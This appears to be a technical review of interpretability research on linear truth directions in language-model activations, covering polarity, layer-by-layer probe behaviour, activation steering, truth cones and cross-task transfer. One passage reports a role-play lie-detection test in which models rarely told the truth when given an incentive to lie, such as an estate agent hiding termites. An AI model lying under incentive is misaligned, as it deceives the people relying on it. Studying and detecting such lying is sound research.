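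They find t_G and t_P by least squares, which minimises the total squared distance between the predicted and actual activations. Let d_A be the average true activation minus the average false one for affirmative statements, and d_N the same difference for negated statements. If half of each set is true and all the sets are the same size, the solution is

t_G = (d_A + d_N)/4

t_P = (d_A − d_N)/4

For a single topic, this is only a change of notation, since any two differences lie in a plane and can be rewritten as a sum and a difference. To find out whether the same two directions work for other topics, Bürger and colleagues used six topics, including cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols and inventors' home countries. They fitted the directions on five and tested them on the sixth. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t_P was accurate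 on the affirmative ones and wrong on almost all the negated ones.

They also ran PCA on 24 points, the average true and average false activations of each affirmative and negated set. The first two components held more than 60% of the variance. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G, and the second had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with t_P. Because each set is centred, its two averages are exact opposites, which leaves only 12 independent vectors. If those were equally long and at right angles to each other, any two components would hold 17% of the variance, which is a fair baseline for the 60%. The first two components therefore capture much more of the variance than they would if the differences between true and false averages were unrelated across sets.

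Statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third prominent component, but some information about truth remained outside the plane. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the training activations, a probe could still separate true from false city statements, probably by using features specific to that topic. A probe trained on what remained of the activations for affirmative and negated statements did not transfer, but adding statements with "and" to its training data made it transfer to compound statements again.

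Their classifier, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), uses t_G and a separate direction for polarity, which lets it set different thresholds for affirmative and negated statements. It also multiplies the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens, because projections tend to shrink in longer statements. The table gives the accuracy in the first version of the study, with standard deviations over repeated training runs.

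| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | 93.9 ± 0.3% | 94.5 ± 0.7% | 82.3 ± 5.6% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1 ± 0.4% | 70.2 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 3.6% |
| larger_than | 98 ± 1% | 90 ± 15% | not given |
| smaller_than | 97 ± 2% | 87 ± 13% | not given |
| Replies in role-play scenarios | 95 ± 2% | 79 ± 8% | 73 ± 12% |

Modelling polarity did no better than logistic regression on new topics, since both methods had seen negated statements in training. It did better on unfamiliar kinds of statement, and its results there varied much less between training samples.

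The role-play scenarios include an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites. One of the researchers sorted the model's replies by hand, and the test used the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Bürger and colleagues later reported a final accuracy of 93.8%. The model rarely told the truth when it had an incentive to lie, so the researchers had only six such replies to check whether the classifier was detecting the lie rather than the incentive.

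Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in LLaMA2-13B, Gemma-7B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B, and added Mistral-7B in the published version of their paper.

### Why a probe can fail completely on negations

A simplified version of the equation explains how one probe can be nearly perfect on affirmative statements and nearly always wrong on their negations. Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles, with lengths g and q. After centring, the four kinds of statement lie at four points in the plane:

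| Statement | Truth τ | Polarity p | τp | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | (g, q) |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−g, −q) |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 | (g, −q) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | (−g, q) |

The line from false to true runs along (g, q) for affirmative statements and along (g, −q) for negated ones. The cosine of the angle between the two lines is

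(g² − q²)/(g² + q²)

A difference-in-means probe trained on the affirmative statements points along (g, q). It gives a true negated statement a score of

(g² − q²)/√(g² + q²)

and a false one the same score with the opposite sign. So the probe reverses the labels when q is larger than g, fails to separate the statements when the two are equal, and works when g is larger.

| g | q | Cosine | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
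|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 | reversed |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | no separation |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | correct |

The three rows match the three stages in LLaMA-2-13B. An increase in g relative to q is enough to move the lines of separation from opposite to aligned, even if neither underlying direction rotates.

The formula also explains why training on both sets helps. Averaging (g, q) and (g, −q) cancels the polarity-sensitive part and leaves only the general direction, (g, 0).

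The right angle between t_G and t_P is a simplification, because the least-squares solution above gives one only if the gap between true and false is equally long for affirmative and negated statements. Real activations also vary around the four points, and this spread determines how accurate a probe is.

Vicidomini measured these quantities at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine between the affirmative and negated lines was −0.415, which would make q about 1.6 times g in the simplified model. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction had 0.954. The two lines were only about 24 degrees past a right angle, so the ranking of true and false statements can reverse almost completely at a moderately negative cosine if the groups are tight.

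When Vicidomini mixed pairs of both polarities, the leading direction of their differences had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The simplified model also predicts this, since the variance is g² along t_G and q² along t_P, so the first component is the polarity-sensitive direction t_P when q is larger. PCA on a mix of affirmative and negated statements can therefore return a direction that misclassifies about half of them, even though the language model represents truth along another direction.

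### How the balance changes from layer to layer

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* followed both directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on the city statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers, it worked on both sets.

Following Bürger and colleagues, the researchers also computed the share of truth-related variance that each direction explained. The last column of the table gives the formula's result with these shares in place of g² and q².

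| Layer | Share of t_P | Share of t_G | Cosine from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |

The cosines are only an illustration, because the two directions need not be at right angles and the shares come from averaged activations. But they fit the probe's results, which are reversed at layer 7 and correct once t_G is stronger. By layer 16, t_G explains more of the variance and t_P's share is falling. Most of the change between layers 7 and 12 comes from t_G, whose share more than triples while t_P's drops only slightly.

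Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of a closely related model, where the two shares are about equal. *Testing the Limits* concludes that the two-dimensional plane is probably a temporary stage in the model's computation rather than a general property of truth directions.

The evidence for a transition is good. Marks and Tegmark saw the same order of events in an older model. Bürger and colleagues may also have favoured the crossover by picking the layer where true and false statements differ most relative to the spread within each group. Both directions add to that difference. In the simplified model, it grows with g² + q², which could easily be largest where both directions are strong.

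But the conclusion conflicts with the claim of universality less than it seems to. Bürger and colleagues claimed that the plane appears in different models and that the general direction works across topics and types of statement, but not that the plane has the same shape at every layer. Many models could go through the same transition at different layers. The number of dimensions is then a property of a layer and a set of statements rather than of a whole model. A researcher who reads activations at layer 7 and one who reads them at layer 20 could reach opposite conclusions about whether truth probes work on negated statements.

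*Testing the Limits* also misleadingly describes the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity. Every city statement in the probe's training data is affirmative, so polarity could not have helped the probe separate true statements from false ones. It must have used something like whether the city and country match, which requires factual knowledge.

A model needs to combine that match with "not" to compute whether a negated statement is true. Adding a fixed vector for "not" would move true and false statements by the same amount, so it could not reverse their order. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), early attention layers move information about "not" to the word it negates so that the two can be combined later, and the last layers play little role. This is compatible with a general truth direction that becomes strong in the middle layers, although activations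 at the negated word and at the full stop may develop at different rates.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a similar progression happens as models grow, with larger models representing more abstract features. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Not all the models they tested had consistent truth directions, and the more capable ones had stronger directions, particularly under negation.

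### Recovering truth and polarity together

Bürger and colleagues used labels for both truth and polarity to find their directions. Schouten and Bloem extended their eigenproblem for contrast pairs to recover both features at once. They wrote four versions of each city statement, affirmative or negated and with the right or the wrong country. Four versions form six pairs, and the two members of a pair always differ in exactly two of three features:

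- "is in France" and "is not in France" differ in polarity and truth
- "is in France" and "is in Australia" differ in truth and in whether the city matches the country
- "is in France" and "is not in Australia" are both true but differ in polarity and match

The other three pairs repeat these combinations, so each feature changes in four of the six. Schouten and Bloem stacked the differences from all the pairs and searched for the directions along which variance grew most relative to the original activations. In layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, the first eigenvector separated true from false held-out statements. The second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements.

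Schouten and Bloem found one more direction than Bürger and colleagues, but the two results agree. The extra direction is polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Bürger and colleagues removed it by centring the affirmative and negated sets separately, which left a plane of the two directions that depend on truth.

The differences between four points span at most three dimensions, so the four versions could never need more than three directions. The right angles are not a finding either, because the method always returns eigenvectors at right angles. The experiment does show that three directions shared by many cities line up with three recognisable features. The method finds these directions without using labels for which statements are true, although someone has to know the right country to write the four versions.

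Models also seem to use a direction for polarity. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) computed a negation direction for each of several languages and added it to or subtracted it from the activations of models translating sentences. In two sizes of Gemma 3 and in Qwen3.5-9B, this reversed the polarity of the translation at least 80% of the time in every language. Random directions typically had no effect. Subtracting the direction also reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 Chinese examples where the models had expressed the negation with an opposite or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling", so the direction isn't tied to the word "not" alone.

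Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used probes with a third label, "neither", and found that the direction for "is true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "is false". They conclude that the two span a space of a few dimensions. The third label could partly explain this result. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements, such as those about invented places, at (0, 1). If the direction for each label runs from the average of the other two groups to that label's group, the "is true" and "is false" directions have a cosine of −0.8 rather than −1, even though true and false statements differ along only one axis.

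### Is the polarity-sensitive direction a separate feature?

In the equation, t_P goes with the product τp, which is the exclusive-or of truth and polarity. This makes it look like a by-product of two more basic features. But the table of four statements shows that τp is 1 exactly when the city matches the country. If m stands for the match, then

m = τp and τ = mp

because p² is always 1. Each of the three features is the exclusive-or of the other two, so the algebra cannot identify the basic ones.

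The order of the layers suggests that the model computes the match before it computes truth. The direction for the match, t_P, is already strong in layers where the general direction, t_G, is still weak, as one would expect if the model first looks up the fact and then applies "not". On this view, the model uses the match to compute the truth value that t_G represents.

The model might instead have one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, with t_G and t_P being only mixtures of the two. Bürger and colleagues argue against this using number comparisons. "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" is grammatically affirmative, so on this view true comparisons like it should separate from false ones along the affirmative direction, which combines t_G and t_P. In LLaMA3-8B, the comparisons separate only along t_G. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model treats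 them as neither affirmative nor negated.

A simpler explanation is that the polarity-sensitive direction represents how closely two terms are associated. Paris and France occur together far more often than Paris and Australia, but fifty-one has no such link with sixty-two. A direction for association would separate true from false statements about cities but not true from false comparisons of numbers. If this is right, the name "polarity-sensitive truth" describes only how the direction behaves on certain datasets. But the number comparisons are a single test case, and the general direction could also be a mixture that happens to work on the statements researchers have tried.

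These descriptions put the statements in the city sets at the same four points, so researchers cannot use probes or plots on those sets to choose between them. The descriptions differ in what should happen when a researcher moves an activation. If later layers use t_G to determine the answer, pushing the activation along t_G should make the model more likely to answer TRUE for both affirmative and negated statements. If later layers still have to combine the match with "not", pushing along t_P should make TRUE more likely for affirmative statements and less likely for negated ones.

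## Moving activations along a truth direction

To test whether a model uses a direction, a researcher adds a vector along that direction to an activation and runs the remaining layers on the result. The direction that best separates the activations for true and false statements isn't always the one that changes the model's output most when added.

### Separating and shifting

Schouten and Bloem describe two ideals for a linear probe. A separating direction is at right angles to the boundary between true and false activations, so the two members of a contrast pair have projections of opposite sign. A shifting direction, t, leads from one member of each pair to the other:

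x₊ = x₋ + αt

where α is a number that may vary from pair to pair. A probe's accuracy tests the first property, and an intervention tests the second. One direction can have both if all other features vary at right angles to it, but not if some nuisance feature varies at a slant.

Suppose the average true activation is (0.5, 0) and the average false one is (−0.5, 0), so the gap between them, δ, is (1, 0). Within each group, a nuisance feature spreads the points along the rising diagonal, and there is a little noise in every direction. The covariance matrix within each group is

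Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]]

which means a variance of 1.1 along each axis and a covariance of 1 between them. For bell-shaped groups like these, the best separating direction is

Σ⁻¹δ = (1.1, −1)/0.21

or (1.1, −1) once the scale is ignored. This direction is about 42 degrees away from the gap.

| Direction | Distance between groups | Standard deviation within a group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, (1, 0) | 1 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
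| Best separator, (1.1, −1) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Projecting onto the separator shrinks the distance between the groups by a quarter, but it also removes most of the spread because the separator is almost at right angles to the nuisance feature.

The separator is less suitable for moving activations. Adding δ to the average false activation gives exactly the average true one. Moving the false average along the separator until its probe score matches that of an average true statement takes it to (0.05, −0.50) instead. This changes the nuisance feature as well as truth, and a later layer that used only the first coordinate would receive just over half of the expected change.

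Adding δ avoids this problem for any linear readout. If a later layer computes β · x, adding δ changes the result by β · δ, which is the difference between the readout's averages for true and false statements. A shift along the separator is sure to have the same effect only if β also points along the separator.

### The difference-in-means probe

Marks and Tegmark turn δ into a probe, which they call a mass-mean probe. For centred activations, its two forms are

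p(x) = σ(δ · x)

p(x) = σ(δᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The first form scores activations along the gap itself. The second corrects for the covariance within the groups, so it scores them along the best separator while keeping δ as the candidate for shifting. It is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. Marks and Tegmark use the corrected form only to test a probe on statements from its own training set, since nuisance features may vary differently elsewhere.

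They also prove that the corrected form gives the same direction as logistic regression if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. A short calculation shows why. With averages at δ/2 and −δ/2 and equal numbers of true and false statements, the log odds that x is true are

−½(x − δ/2)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − δ/2) + ½(x + δ/2)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + δ/2) = δᵀΣ⁻¹x

Logistic regression fits the log odds with a linear function, so with enough data it converges to Σ⁻¹δ. The experiments had far less data than this requires. A probe for the cities set had about 1,200 training statements, while each activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates. With so few statements, there are nearly always many linear boundaries that separate the training data perfectly, and logistic regression tends towards the one with the widest margin.

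The gap δ is also the direction to remove to erase a label from the activations. Researchers at EleutherAI proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess once the two groups have the same average, and that δ is the only single direction whose removal makes the averages equal. In the example, removing (1.1, −1) leaves the averages 0.67 apart, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.63. Removing δ, which is (1, 0), lowers the AUROC of every linear probe to 0.5.

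### Changing the verdict on a translation

Marks and Tegmark used these directions to try to make LLaMA-2 treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They took the directions from one dataset and tested them on another, the Spanish translations. Their prompt has two solved examples, one giving "goat" as the meaning of "fruta" (FALSE) and one giving "meat" as the meaning of "carne" (TRUE). A third translation follows, and the model has to supply the verdict. The experiment has four steps:

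1. Fit a probe to a training set such as cities, using the same full-stop activations as in the PCA plots.
2. Scale the probe's direction to a vector θ, chosen so that adding θ to the average false activation gives it the probe score of the average true one.
3. Add θ to the activations of each false translation, or subtract it from those of each true one. This is done at every token and layer in the group that patching had picked out, over the statement's last token and the full stop.
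4. Record the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and average it over the statements.

Let D_true and D_false be the averages for true and false statements without any change, and D*_false the average for false statements after the shift. The normalized indirect effect is

NIE = (D*_false − D_false)/(D_true − D_false)

If D_true is 0.6, D_false is −0.4 and the shift raises D_false to 0.45, the NIE is 0.85/1 = 0.85, meaning the shift has closed 85% of the gap. These values are invented, because Marks and Tegmark report only the ratios. For the change from true to false, true and false statements swap places in the formula.

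| Training set | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| cities | Difference in means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| cities + neg_cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| cities + neg_cities | Difference in means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| cities + neg_cities | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
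| larger_than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| larger_than | Difference in means | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | Difference in means | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | CCS | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |
| likely | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
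| likely | Difference in means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

Moving activations along a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations can almost completely reverse the 13B model's true and false labels for statements about what Spanish words mean. The difference-in-means direction had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons on true and false statements. Both exceptions involved making the 70B model label true statements as false, which every method did well. But the three kinds of probe classify the translations with very similar accuracy, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction shifts the output.

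Some of this advantage comes from the scaling. Step 2 sets θ to the part of δ that lies along the probe's direction. For difference in means that is all of δ, but for a probe at an angle to δ it is shorter by a factor of the cosine of that angle. In the two-number example, the separator's shift has a length of 0.74 instead of 1. With thousands of coordinates the angle could be much larger, which would make logistic regression's shift much shorter. We would need to compare shifts of equal length to tell whether its direction is worse or its shift is just too short.

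The same rule may explain a result that puzzled Marks and Tegmark. Adding smaller_than to larger_than made the difference-in-means probe more accurate on the Spanish translations, but on the 13B model its NIE fell from .71 to .26 and from .79 to .53. In that model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two sets, so pooling the sets cancels most of the difference between the true and false means and leaves a short θ. In the 70B model, they separate in a common direction, and the NIE barely changed.

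By contrast, adding neg_cities to cities raised the NIE of difference in means in both models. This is some of the best evidence in the table that the models use truth. Pooling the two sets cancels the association between city and country in the shift, which should have weakened the effect if the models' true-or-false answers depended mainly on that association.

### What "local" means

This kind of intervention is local because it changes only the activations over two tokens, at some of the layers, during one forward pass on one prompt. The weights are unchanged, so the next prompt runs normally. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every later prompt.

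A local intervention can still be large. Marks and Tegmark add θ at each layer in the group, and these shifts accumulate in the residual stream. By the last of these layers, an activation may have moved by several times the natural gap between the activations for true and false statements.

A push that changes the model's verdict may also change other outputs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a stricter test that shifts the activation at the last token alone and compares the change in the log probability of correct tokens with the change for random tokens. If a push raised the log probability of a correct token by 1.5 and that of random tokens by 1.2, only the difference of 0.3 would count as an effect on the answer. Marks and Tegmark's score already cancels a change that raises TRUE and FALSE by the same amount. But they did not test random directions, so their results don't show how much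 of the effect a push of the same size in a random direction would produce.

### The direction from probable text

The experiment's closest thing to a control is the "likely" set, whose labels record only how probable a text's last token is. Probes trained on it are poor truth classifiers, yet its difference-in-means direction reaches .70 and .54 on the 13B model. It makes the model treat false statements as true about as well as the direction from larger_than does, and much better than the direction from both number sets.

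Marks and Tegmark suggest the likely cause is that truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish translations. A model that answered TRUE whenever the English word seemed to fit the Spanish one would give nearly the same answers as one that judged by truth. Moving an activation towards "this ending fits" would change the answers of both models.

A theorem from EleutherAI suggests that a much looser connection would be enough. Suppose a model bases its output on some unknown linear readout, β · x, and this readout predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. It then has to score higher on average for the positive examples than for the negative ones, so

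β · δ > 0

and adding δ moves the readout in the intended direction. No other direction comes with this guarantee. In the two-number example, a readout of β = (1, 2) rises by 1 when we add (1, 0), but falls by 0.9 when we add the separator (1.1, −1).

This guarantee helps explain why difference in means shifts outputs so reliably, but it also makes a successful shift weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. It covers any feature that correlates with the labels, including common belief, association and probability. If the readout behind the model's verdicts also distinguishes probable from improbable endings a little better than chance, the "likely" direction has to push those verdicts towards TRUE, though the size of the push doesn't follow from the theorem.

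An NIE of .85 therefore can't count in full as evidence that the model uses truth. A fairer measure is how far it exceeds the "likely" baseline:

| Model and change | cities + neg_cities | likely | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, false to true | .85 | .70 | .15 |
| 13B, true to false | .97 | .54 | .43 |
| 70B, false to true | .81 | .68 | .13 |
| 70B, true to false | .95 | .27 | .68 |

The evidence is much stronger for making the model treat true statements as false than for the reverse. Probability alone seems able to produce most of the change from false to true, at least on these sentences.

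Marks and Tegmark ran the intervention only on affirmative translations. For these statements, moving activations towards truth, association or probability should make the model more likely to answer TRUE. Distinguishing between the three would require negated translations, so the experiment can't show whether the model's answers depend on the general direction or the polarity-sensitive one.

### Random controls and failed pushes

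Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared a probe's direction with random directions. They fitted a logistic regression probe to right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They added the probe's direction to the activations at every token while Qwen2-7B answered 617 held-out questions. The error rate was 56% with no shift, 52% with the largest shift towards correctness and 61% with the largest shift away from it. Over the same range, a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, and a direction at right angles to the probe's changed it by 0.3 points. Across six models, the probe's direction changed the error rate by 2.8 to 10 points.

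So the effect is specific to the direction, but it is far smaller than the reversals on Spanish words. In Marks and Tegmark's task, the model only has to choose between TRUE and FALSE, whereas answering an open question requires a particular fact, which a push along one direction can't supply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast and reports that pushing along a correctness direction had much the same effect with either sign and changed the answers to only a handful of borderline questions.

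Other directions that detect well have failed to control a model's output. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy. Removing its direction from the activations of Minerva-7B did not restore the true answer in any of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while removing the direction for the false answer's token restored it in 11. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a difference-in-means direction separated real from made-up entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more. This was probably because the direction had picked up differences in how the prompts were built.

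Making a model's answers more truthful by moving its activations is also weak evidence about where the model stores truth. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. They chose the 16 heads whose outputs best predicted whether an answer was truthful. Adding difference-in-means vectors at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. However, when they trained the edits to produce truthful answers, edits at random heads worked as well as edits at the chosen ones. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, none of which predicted truthfulness well, editing the single head was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

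Marks and Tegmark's 70B results fit this pattern. Patching had not shown a group of important activations over the full stop for Spanish translations in that model, but shifting activations there still changed its verdicts. However, Marks and Tegmark derived their directions from plain statements and did not train them to change an output, so the directions' success is harder to dismiss than that of an optimised edit.

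### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked whether more than one direction can change a model's verdict. They borrowed the idea of a concept cone from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, who had used it to study how models decline harmful requests. A cone starts from k directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and contains every combination

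λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + ... + λₖvₖ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In a truth cone, every such combination should change the model's verdict, not just the k starting directions.

Yu and colleagues found the cones by training. They gave five models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and restricted the answer to "Yes" or "No". The training adjusts each direction v to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

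- the addition loss is low if adding v to the activations of false statements makes the model answer "Yes"
- the ablation loss is low if removing v from the activations of true statements makes it answer "No"
- the retention loss is low if removing v barely changes the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

Ablation removes v by replacing each activation x with x − (v · x)v. Yu and colleagues ablated v at every token and layer and added v at every token of one layer, so both interventions were less local than Marks and Tegmark's. They drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often ablation turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one. The table gives the average percentage for cones of one to five dimensions. The one-dimensional cone is the difference-in-means direction.

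| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, almost any direction from a five-dimensional cone reverses the answer. In the two small models, the cones stop working at fewer dimensions. No model in the table does better with several dimensions than with one, although Yu and colleagues write that extra dimensions generally improve the effect. They don't give separate success rates for addition. Responses to unrelated instructions changed little, which suggests that the ablations did not simply damage the models.

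These results show that many directions can change the answer, but it is less clear whether those directions represent truth. A direction for "answer Yes" would also satisfy both the addition and ablation losses. The interventions also worked best at the last token of the prompt, where the activations may already contain the answer. When Yu and colleagues lifted the restriction on the output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions are not tied to the English words, but they could still represent agreement instead of truth. Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish the two, since "Yes" would then be the right answer for false statements.

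Ablation can also push every answer towards the same response. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when the first coordinate of an activation is positive, and that true statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, 2). Removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) moves them to (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1.32, 1.76), so the model now answers "No" to both. This happens because the ablation also removes part of the second coordinate, which is the same for true and false statements, and this shifts all the activations towards "No". Training that rewards "No" for true statements could easily find directions like this one.

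Moving activations along any of several directions can change a model's answer even if the model uses only one direction to determine it. If a later layer adds up five coordinates to determine the answer, increasing any of the five raises the total, even though their axes are at right angles to one another. Moving in any direction in the cone between those axes also raises the total, but the layer uses only that one sum.

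The angles between directions don't resolve the question either. Yu and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-9B only the first direction of each cone was at all similar to the difference-in-means direction, with a cosine between 0.12 and 0.23. The other directions had cosines below 0.00000001 in absolute value. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.01, so values this close to zero almost certainly come from the procedure, not from the model. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that removing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, although the two were at right angles. They therefore trained new directions with an extra loss that penalises this interference, and still found several that changed refusals. Yu and colleagues did not run this test for truth.

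Cho and colleagues searched for a small set of dimensions that would reverse the model's internal classification when swapped between the activations of a right and a wrong answer. In five models, the best results came from swapping one to five dimensions. The best result for GPT-2-Large used only one, which suggests that the number depends on the model.

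## Whether one direction serves all subjects and tasks

A truth direction found with statements about cities would be of little use if it worked only on cities. In early work, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities or number comparisons and tested them on their other datasets. They concluded that large enough models represent truth in a way that carries over to new subjects and sentence structures. All their datasets consist of single declarative sentences, so the results are weak evidence about longer answers, summaries or calculations.

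### Training on forty-one datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of tasks on Llama-2-7B-chat. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, then on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. The eight test datasets came from three other kinds of task: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the residual stream.

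| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| TruthfulQA | eight other datasets | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets | the same eight | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| 41 datasets and the eight themselves | the same eight | 79.1% | 71.6% |

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA performs close to chance on other datasets. Training on 41 datasets raises accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model whether the answer is right. Ten examples per dataset work about as well as 800, so the variety of the data matters more than the amount. Liu and colleagues take this as support for a universal truth direction.

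Many of the datasets contained only right answers, and GPT-4 wrote most of the missing wrong ones, so a probe could score well on new tasks by detecting GPT-4's style. That style can't explain the whole result, because the sentence-completion datasets come with their own wrong endings, and the difference-in-means probe still averaged 68% on them.

### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to the opposite conclusion, that the direction differs between tasks. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology, mathematics and reading comprehension. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a linear probe for each dataset on the activation at the end of the answer. These probes predict whether the model's own answer is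 correct, so they may respond to how difficult the question was.

The probes transferred well among three general-knowledge datasets but usually poorly between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the more similar pairs tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh still gave much lower scores than training on the seventh itself. A more complex classifier, which combined 16 small neural networks, did no better. Azizian and colleagues also used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six directions, but this still scored lower than training on the seventh.

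The failures of transfer are clear, but "orthogonal" overstates how different the directions are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so two probes with a cosine of 0.3 probably have something in common.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few coordinates as possible, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This is weaker evidence, since two sparse probes could detect the same direction through different coordinates.

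In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared difference-in-means directions for right and wrong answers to school science questions, high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They argue that these low cosines explain why the science direction helps much less on TruthfulQA than a direction fitted to TruthfulQA.

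One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions were nearly at right angles. Yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by the model's probabilities, while the biology direction gave no improvement. The biology direction probably came from too few examples, and the resulting noise would also lower its cosine with the science direction.

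### Typos, translations and irrelevant premises

A probe may also fail because the wording has changed. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, inserting "not", or machine-translating the text into French and Spanish. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered set, so their experiment shows whether a model still separates true from false among the altered statements. It doesn't test whether a direction found on the original statements still works on the altered ones.

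Probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but it fell as the alterations made the text less probable to the model. Haller and colleagues found the same trend with three other datasets and in most of the ten models they tested. Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly raised the AUROC but did not slow the decline.

Adding "not" to the statements did not change the AUROC, which suggests that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes' directions. With typos, however, even a probe trained on misspelled text does worse. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle, but part of the decline may come from damage to the statements, since a typo can make a city's name unrecognisable and a machine translation can change the meaning.

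Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, varied the text before a statement. In one item, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June, and the premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. They trained a difference-in-means probe on Llama 2-7B using items without premises, then applied it to items with premises. The average score was 0.49 without premises, but with premises it rose to 0.71 for right answers and fell to 0.31 for wrong ones.

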